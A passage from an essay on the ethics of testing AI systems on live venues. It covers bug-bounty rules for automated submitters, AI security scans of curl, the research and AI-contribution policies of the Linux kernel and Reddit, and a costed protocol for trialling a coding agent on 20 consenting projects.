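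The two companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce. OpenAI published its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Brown said a member of the IMO's board had asked the company to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so. But Harmonic, another AI company that took part, said the board had asked participants to hold their results until 28 July. DeepMind published on 21 July, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had waited for permission. He said the board's original request was to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

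Both accounts of the request could be true if different people at the IMO said different things. The organisers could put pressure only on companies that wanted official marks. Anybody can attempt published problems and hire graders, so OpenAI still got publicity after refusing to cooperate, though it went without the IMO's certification. The organisers would have had a stronger case if they had published a single rule, with a date, before the contest.

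The students risked losing public attention during the one week when people might have noticed their achievement, even though they were not judging the AI and its entries didn't affect their medals. Contest organizers can easily agree to mark six more solutions and still care a great deal about when somebody announces the result.

The IMO's coordinators could certify only that the proofs were correct. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's score but said the IMO couldn't verify how companies had produced their solutions, including how much computing power they used or whether people had helped.

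### What bug-bounty platforms require of automated submitters

Some of the most active users of bounty platforms are now programs, so the platforms have had to write rules for them. HackerOne permits AI-driven tools, which it calls hackbots, but requires people to check the tools' findings before submission. XBOW said in 2025 that its findings were fully automated but that its security team reviewed them before submission to comply with this policy. HackerOne also holds operators responsible for whatever their tools do and requires them to follow the rules of each company's programme, which may forbid automated scanning.

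The human check can't prevent every wasted report, because the sender can't see what others have already reported. By XBOW's own count, companies had marked about 200 of its roughly 1,060 reports as duplicates and about 200 more as "informative".

HackerOne also lets a company restrict reports from people with a poor record, much as X does with AI note writers. Details of a flaw normally stay private until the company agrees to publish them, although a sender can still advertise its totals and leaderboard rank. These terms cover bug hunting and do not include a company's consent to take part in a test. They may still be enough for a test that sends only checked, in-scope reports, because the company offered to pay for valid reports.

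Projects that run their own intake can set harsher terms. curl warned people who sent rubbish, "We will ban you and ridicule you in public" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*). OpenAI says in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) that it generally won't take part in bug bounties, that an engineer will review each automated finding before it goes out, and that it will usually publish only with the maintainer's consent. This is the sender's promise and doesn't mean that the recipients have agreed to anything.

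### Who judged, who paid and who published

| Arrangement | Who agreed | What the judges knew | Limit on volume | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan of curl | Stenberg, for curl | AI had produced the findings | One scan | Sponsor probably paid for computing; no known payment to curl | curl published its verdict |
| Trail of Bits and OpenAI | Unknown | An engineer had probably used AI | One week of work | Not public | curl published the totals |
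| OSS Scanner | A curl maintainer, for the project | AI had produced the findings | None evident for the first batch; projects can pause | Anthropic funds the scanning | curl, unless Anthropic validates a finding |
| ICLR workshop | Conference leaders and organisers | 3 of 43 papers might be AI-made | Three papers | No known payment to reviewers | Joint agreement on the papers; Sakana AI announced the scores |
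| Community Notes | X | Each AI note has a label | Depends on earlier ratings | Developers run the AI; raters are volunteers | X releases notes and ratings |
| Olympiad, official entries | IMO and participating companies | Coordinators probably knew | Six problems per system | Not public | IMO set the date for participants |
| HackerOne | Companies that open programmes | Depends on what the sender reveals | Programme rules and the sender's record | Companies pay triagers and bounties | Usually both sides must agree |

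The table has no case in which a sponsor is known to have paid volunteers for judging, whereas METR paid its maintainers by the hour. Sponsors mostly pay for computing. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. The donations could pay for about 27,000 hours of review at METR's higher rate of $150 an hour, if the recipients spent them that way. Credits can help maintainers find or patch flaws, but they don't pay for maintainers' time.

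The newer scanning programme has a similar gap, because scanning was never the main expense for an overstretched project. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund, again in credits, for organisations that help maintainers. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that this fund keeps OSS Scanner free.

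### How typical are the venues that agree?

Projects that join these schemes tend to be the ones that can handle the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* accepts established projects that are important to security, and Anthropic says the service is for those already keeping up with verified reports of serious flaws. This restriction is responsible because it keeps 45 unchecked findings away from a lone volunteer, but it also means the scheme can't show how such a volunteer would be affected. At launch, maintainers had submitted 116 enrolment requests, according to Infobae. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other projects considered enrolling and decided against it.

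curl is unusual even among these projects, because it has a full-time lead developer and a security team to share the reports. Other AI tools had also found most of the easy bugs before Mythos saw the code, so Mythos might find far more in a project that nobody had scanned. curl's results therefore probably understate what a model can find elsewhere and overstate how well other projects would handle it.

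The person who agrees may not be the person who does the work. Dymond submitted curl's enrolment, and several maintainers then "worked fiercely" on the findings for days. Stenberg writes that the project joined willingly, so there doesn't seem to have been a dispute, but a larger or less friendly team could easily have one. At ICLR, the organisers agreed to three papers, and the reviewers spent their time assessing them. The AlphaStar matches were fairer to players, since each of them opted in personally.

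### Can the sponsor shape what gets reported?

A sponsor can influence the evidence without asking anyone to lie, by scanning hundreds of projects and quoting the maintainers who were impressed. Help Net Security's coverage of the OSS Scanner launch quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, who said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. Stenberg initially said the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Both men may have accurately described what they received, but a company choosing a quotation for an announcement would presumably prefer Arapov's.

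A sponsor also chooses which results to measure. Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 findings from an early version of the scanner and judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. That is an 88% success rate, compared with 11% at curl. But the testers assessed only findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, whereas it had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low. They also applied Anthropic's criteria rather than a project's own. A maintainer deciding whether to enrol should expect reports like those curl received as well as ones like those the testers assessed.

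Money can also make partners more cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI both joined a $12.5 million funding round for Alpha-Omega, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also contributed. Alpha-Omega then helped offer projects a scan by Anthropic's model. There is no sign that Alpha-Omega tried to influence Stenberg's verdict, but a project that hopes for a grant has a reason to soften its criticism.

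Confidentiality gives a sponsor more direct control. Project Glasswing's partners originally had to keep their findings within the programme, but Anthropic loosened this rule in May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Secrecy can be justified before a project has fixed a flaw, but that is no reason to withhold the number of false alarms. Stenberg withheld the details of the one real Mythos vulnerability until curl could release a fix, but immediately said publicly that the other four findings were wrong.

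## What should an evaluator disclose, and whose permission is needed?

An evaluator who has partnered with a venue can agree on terms with it directly, but other evaluators have to start from the rules that venues publish. Most of these rules cover AI-made work and don't mention research, though a few venues have rules on research too.

### Venue rules on research

The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* appears to be the guide to good practice that the kernel's Technical Advisory Board promised researchers after the University of Minnesota affair. Anyone may study the kernel's public record, such as its code and mailing lists, if they follow ordinary research ethics. But research on developers must be "distinctly opt-in". The researcher must give each developer involved full disclosure and get their explicit agreement, so the kernel's leaders can't consent for them.

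Sending a patch counts as interacting with a developer, but under the guidelines developers have already consented to good-faith contributions. That consent doesn't cover deliberately flawed patches or misleading statements, so repeating the 2020 emails would clearly break the rules.

It is less clear how the rules apply to an evaluator who sends a sound, honestly described patch and records the maintainer's reaction. A commenter on LWN's note about the affair objected that, on a strict view, even an ordinary patch would become an experiment on humans if somebody later reported it in a paper. One way to draw the line is by the evaluator's reason for sending the patch. An evaluator who would have sent it anyway can write about it later, much as anyone can study the public record, but one who sent it to study the maintainer's reaction should have asked first.

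The guidelines demand full disclosure and make no exception for blinding, so they might also rule out hiding which patches are AI-made. An evaluator who wants to do this should ask the advisory board, which takes questions on a private mailing list. The guidelines discourage even surveys, as "a one-way demand placed on busy developers", and suggest that researchers present their projects at developer events instead. Those events would also be a good place to find volunteers for a test.

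In Wikipedia's essay on research, editors welcome studies of the encyclopedia, including those that need volunteers, but point researchers to the policy that Wikipedia is not a laboratory. Wikipedia's "Do not create hoaxes" page offers an alternative to covertly planting false statements to see whether editors notice. A researcher can look for existing errors, check how long they have lasted and correct them. Wu and Lu got their most striking result in a similar way, from the kernel's history.

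Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* for developers and researchers would cover much of what the Zurich team did, though it has no clause specifically on experiments. It requires automated accounts to register and researchers to get approval before collecting data through Reddit's programming interface, and it bans using the data to infer sensitive characteristics such as political affiliation. In a 2026 clarification of its sitewide rules, Reddit added that AI agents count as apps and must identify themselves, and it banned using scripts or AI to create accounts. Automated accounts that follow the rules carry an "App" label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

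An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still need a forum's permission. According to 404 Media, Reddit's chief legal officer wrote that the 2025 experiment had broken the forum's rules as well as the company's user agreement and rules. Permission from either the company or the moderators alone wouldn't have been enough.

### Venue rules on AI-made work

Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and none in the other 882. According to Rahman and colleagues, 78% of those policies permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement.

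Many projects have only recently begun to write AI policies, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a missing policy as permission. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, analysed the AI rules of 67 projects and related communities as they stood in February 2026. Among the repositories they sampled, the median policy dated from November 2025. Because the rules are so new, an evaluator should recheck them before each round of submissions.

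Yang and colleagues found that some projects prohibit AI contributions, some accept them if a person takes responsibility, and others apply their existing quality standards regardless of how the code was written. Accepting AI-written patches, even without extra conditions, does not give a stranger permission to run a study by sending patches chosen for their research value, timing the replies and publishing the results.

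Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should state which tools they used, what prompts they gave, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested it. They must also be able to defend everything they submit. Individual maintainers may then treat the patch normally, demand extra tests, review it after human-written submissions or reject it. So even if the kernel project as a whole agreed to accept AI patches, each maintainer could still refuse them.

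*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires a person to take legal responsibility for every patch. An AI agent may not sign off on a patch and "must never send anything itself", so an evaluator can't test a fully autonomous submitter on the kernel without an exception.

Patches made with AI help carry an "Assisted-by" line, which at first named the model and its version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed replacing the name with "LLM" (large language model), arguing that the line gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* put the change to other developers and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the line from patches before applying them. By September, the copy of the rules in one developer's version of the kernel used the shorter form. An evaluator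 who uses that form has to record separately which model wrote each patch.

Labels that rely on the contributor can fail in other ways. The moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, found that some people added unnecessary notices, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The moderators are now trying automatic labels based on an AI-text detector. An evaluator knows exactly what its system wrote, so these problems give it little reason to omit a label.

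GitHub gives projects more direct control by letting them accept pull requests only from collaborators or turn them off altogether. An evaluator who finds pull requests closed should take that as a refusal and not send the patch by email instead.

GitHub's bounty team requires a working proof of concept for security reports. The kernel's rules for AI assistants require an attempt to reproduce any nontrivial bug, and a tested fix.

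### From archived data to covert tests

The table below is a proposal for choosing a method. It draws on these rules and on the earlier arguments about consent, but no venue or ethics board has adopted it. An evaluator would start with the first row and move to a lower one only when the methods in the rows above it can't answer the question.

| Method | Whose permission is needed | What to disclose | What justifies moving to the next row |
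|---|---|---|---|
| Archived data | The platform's, where its rules require approval for data access | The source and the method, without exposing individual reviewers | The records can't answer the question, for example because the agent is new |
| Paid private review | Each reviewer's | The sponsor, the use of AI, the kind of study, the pay and the publication plans | The question is whether a project would accept and keep the work |
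| Opt-in venue | The venue's and that of everyone who will review | All of the above, plus the number of submissions, the dates and the limit on hours | The question is how projects that did not volunteer respond to unrequested work |
| Disclosed submission within the venue's rules | The standing invitation covers the submission; any further permission that the venue requires for research | At the top of each submission, that AI made it, that the evaluator will record the response, and how to decline | Disclosure itself would destroy the answer, and the answer matters to people outside the evaluator's team |
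| Covert test | The venue's leaders and an independent ethics board; for an audit of people with power over others, the board's alone | Everything to the leaders and the board beforehand, and to each participant afterwards | Not applicable |

Testing a new model is an obvious reason to go beyond archived material, but only for questions about that model. The next step is private review, because it puts no users at risk. The evaluator doesn't need the project's permission, since an open-source licence lets anyone copy the code, but may need permission from a reviewer's employer if it pays for the reviewer's time.

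In an opt-in venue, one maintainer shouldn't be able to consent for everyone else. The evaluator can ask the project to name the people who will review the submissions, then get agreement from each of them. People who join the discussion later can learn about the study from a note in the project's contribution guide. Getting individual agreement is slower than dealing with one representative, and it may fail in a large project whose reviewers change every week. The evaluator can then limit the test to a part of the project with a stable team.

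The fourth method is the hardest to defend to both maintainers and evaluators. Some maintainers will object that a notice at the top of a pull request still uses their time, and evaluators will object that it invites people to close the request. Both are right, but a short notice takes perhaps a minute to read and lets maintainers choose whether to continue before the long part of the work begins. If they decline, the evaluator should close the request and leave their response out of the analysis, but report how many people declined. The kernel's rules don't permit even this when the aim is to study developers' behaviour, because developers must agree before the patch is sent.

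A covert test on the kernel would be ruled out for the same reason, even if its leaders approved. Covert tests elsewhere would still have to meet the conditions set out earlier.

A commenter on LWN's note compared the kernel study to the fake phishing emails that companies send to see which employees click. Another replied that somebody senior has approved those emails, and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow such monitoring. Volunteers have no employment contract, so a project's leaders need some other basis for consenting on their behalf, such as a vote by members.

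Stricter rules needn't end experiments on online communities. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, calls the Reddit experiment unethical but defends experiments that researchers conduct openly.

### What else does an evaluator owe?

Permission says little about how the evaluator should behave once the test begins. Some of the remaining duties are already rules at particular venues, while others are proposals:

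| Duty | Present status |
|---|---|
| A person checks each submission before it goes out | A rule at some venues, including the kernel and HackerOne |
| A named contact answers questions | Partly a rule; the kernel requires a responsible person who can defend the patch |
| Participants get a debriefing | Common in research ethics after deception; a proposal for company tests |
| A limit on reviewers' hours | Proposal |
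| A rule for stopping early | Proposal |
| Removal of whatever the test leaves behind | Proposal as a general duty |
| Publication of the hours that reviewers spent | Proposal |

The human check is the most contested of these duties on scientific grounds. If a person discards the agent's worst patches, the acceptance rate measures the agent and the person together. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping every rejected draft, publishing the number of rejections, and letting the checker reject patches but not repair them. They still won't learn what maintainers would have done with the rejected patches, but that is a reasonable loss if it spares maintainers patches already known to be bad. Private review is better for measuring an agent's unfiltered output.

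A contact address is easy to provide, but naming an individual can expose them to abuse when people are angry. An evaluator can instead give the organisation's name and an address that someone reads every working day. That person needs the authority to stop the test, so that a maintainer who finds something alarming doesn't have to wait for the organisation to hold a meeting.

A limit on hours is hard to apply because maintainers rarely log their time, and asking them to do so adds work. Rough estimates to the nearest half hour would be enough. The limit could also bias the result if difficult patches use it up and the evaluator never sends the rest. Reporting those patches as unsent, not as failures, at least lets readers see that this happened.

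Stopping early creates a different bias. An agent can have a bad first month by chance, and a company might use a stopping rule to hide an embarrassing result. To prevent this, the evaluator should write the rule before the test starts, give it to the participating projects and publish all the data it collected before stopping.

Unfinished submissions also need attention because they clutter a project's list of pull requests and make it harder to set priorities, as Rahman and colleagues explain in their study of stalled pull requests. Many projects use a bot that marks a request as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it seven days later. An evaluator who abandons a request could leave it open for 67 days, or indefinitely if the project has no such bot.

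After a test, the evaluator should not delete everything, because the discussion may contain useful advice and the project may need a record of what happened. The evaluator should close its open requests, shut down accounts it no longer needs and give the project a list of any merged code from the test. If the project wants that code removed, the evaluator should write the patch. On a forum, a visible correction is usually better than deletion, which would leave other people's replies without context.

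Evaluators may also hold copies of what other people wrote. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* forbids researchers to keep more data than their project strictly needs and requires them to refresh their data to reflect users' deletions. A study plan should therefore allow for the loss of some original evidence.

Debriefing can cause distress, especially to a maintainer who learns that they approved an embarrassing mistake, and it takes more of their time. But somebody who may have merged faulty code needs to know about it, and anyone the evaluator deceived should hear from the evaluator before reading about it in the press. The evaluator can do both in a short private message and put the details in a separate document for those who want them.

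Publishing even a rough range of reviewers' hours for each test is better than publishing nothing, because others could then add up the hours across tests. They could also see whether an impressive number of merges took ten hours of other people's work or a thousand. Companies may resist, arguing that the figures are rough and that competitors will misuse them.

### A worked protocol for 20 projects

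Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often real projects accept a new coding agent's fixes, and 20 projects agree to take part. Each will receive up to five fixes, for a maximum of 100. The projects choose the bugs from their own lists of open issues, so that any good fix is useful to them. All fixes come from an account that openly belongs to the study.

The evaluator sends each project one fix every four weeks, which makes the test last 20 weeks. Before anything goes out, a member of the evaluator's team checks the agent's drafts. The calculation assumes that the team checks 125 drafts and holds back 25. It pays reviewers METR's higher rate of $150 an hour, whatever they decide, and uses the same rate for its own staff. The review time of 1.5 hours per fix, including follow-up questions, is also an assumption, as are all the other times in the table:

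| Work | Calculation | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects agree on terms | 20 projects × 1 hour | 20 | $3,000 |
| Projects review the fixes | 100 fixes × 1.5 hours | 150 | $22,500 |
| Projects attend a debriefing | 20 projects × 0.5 hours | 10 | $1,500 |
| **Total for the projects** | | **180** | **$27,000** |
| Evaluator checks the drafts | 125 drafts × 1 hour | 125 | $18,750 |
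| **Total** | | **305** | **$45,750** |

Each project would spend about nine hours on the test. For a volunteer who gives the project three hours a week, that is 15% of their time over the 20 weeks. This is a lot to ask even with pay, so the fixes shouldn't all arrive at once.

The agreement limits each project's time to 12 hours, and the evaluator sets aside $36,000 to pay for all 240 hours if necessary. If reviews take three hours each instead of the estimated 1.5, each project will have time for only three fixes, because the terms and the debriefing take 1.5 hours and leave 10.5. The evaluator would then send 60 fixes instead of 100.

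A project can leave at any time without giving a reason. The evaluator pauses the whole test if the agent contacts anyone outside the study or if a reviewer finds a serious security flaw in a fix. The test resumes only after the evaluator has found the cause and told the participating projects.

The evaluator also stops early if the agent performs too poorly. Suppose the evaluator decides beforehand that an acceptance rate below 30% would make the agent unsuitable for release. After the first two rounds, the evaluator has sent 40 fixes, and projects would accept 12 on average if the true rate were 30%. The evaluator stops if they have accepted six or fewer.

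| Agent's true acceptance rate | Chance that the test stops after 40 fixes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 90% |

The rule would rarely stop a test of an adequate agent and would usually stop a test of a very poor one. By that stage, the projects would have spent 60 hours on reviews and 20 on the terms, and the debriefing would add ten. Stopping then would save them 90 hours and save the evaluator $13,500 in reviewers' pay. The percentages are slightly optimistic because they were calculated as if every decision were independent. Two decisions by the same project are likely to be similar because the same people may have made them.

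That resemblance also affects the final result. Suppose the test runs to the end and the projects accept 45 of the 100 fixes. With independent decisions, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The usual correction divides the number of fixes by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of fixes per project, and ρ measures how similar the decisions within a project are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five fixes per project and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8. The 100 fixes then count as about 56 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 13 points.

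The evaluator could restore the smaller margin of error by sending one fix to each of 100 projects. But all 100 would then have to agree on terms and attend a debriefing, which would raise the projects' total time from 180 hours to 300. Twenty projects seem a fair compromise, since the extra precision would take up 120 more hours of other people's time.

The evaluator should report the 25 rejected drafts beside the headline rate. If the projects would have refused all 25, the acceptance rate would be 45 of 125 drafts, or 36%. If they would have accepted all 25, it would be 56%. The evaluator should also report the hours the projects spent, which were 180 for 45 fixes, or four hours per fix. Each project can compare that with the time it would have needed to fix the bug itself.

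### Who could enforce these rules?

Conferences have the most obvious power over academics. Since the kernel study, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has been able to reject papers on ethical grounds. It and other conferences could also ask authors who tested a live venue to state who gave permission, how many submissions they sent and how many hours the venue's reviewers spent on them. The conference's own reviewers could check those claims against the venue's public rules. This disclosure would come after the damage, but researchers who expect to be asked have a reason to get permission before testing.

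Funders can make a grant conditional on the venue's permission, and they can investigate a study afterwards. Ts'o, the kernel developer, wrote in a comment on LWN's note that a complaint about the Minnesota study had reached the National Science Foundation, which had funded it. No outcome seems to be public.

Conferences and funders have little influence over a company that pays for its own test. Platforms have more, because a company needs accounts to reach anybody. Under its policy for developers and researchers, Reddit can revoke access to its data and suspend apps, accounts and domains. GitHub and HackerOne could require evaluators to register a test and accept a limit on its size, and suspend those who don't. The main difficulty is detecting unregistered tests. Reddit caught most of the Zurich team's accounts but apparently didn't recognise them as an experiment. A registration rule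 would mostly bind companies that want to advertise their results, since the announcement would reveal the test.

Venues can refuse submissions and ban people, but doing so takes their own time. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, offered to document the kernel's policy on AI tools but didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy still helps, because a maintainer can cite it to reject a patch without a long argument.

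Projects also need to show restraint when imposing bans. A commenter on LWN's note thought that kernel maintainers should take suspicious submissions to the advisory board instead of banning a whole university on their own authority. Another replied that a project's first duty is to its users, so it should remove suspect code and warn people at once. A project can do both by removing the code immediately and leaving any decision about a ban to people not involved in the argument. In Minnesota's case, that might have spared the contributors who had nothing to do with the study.
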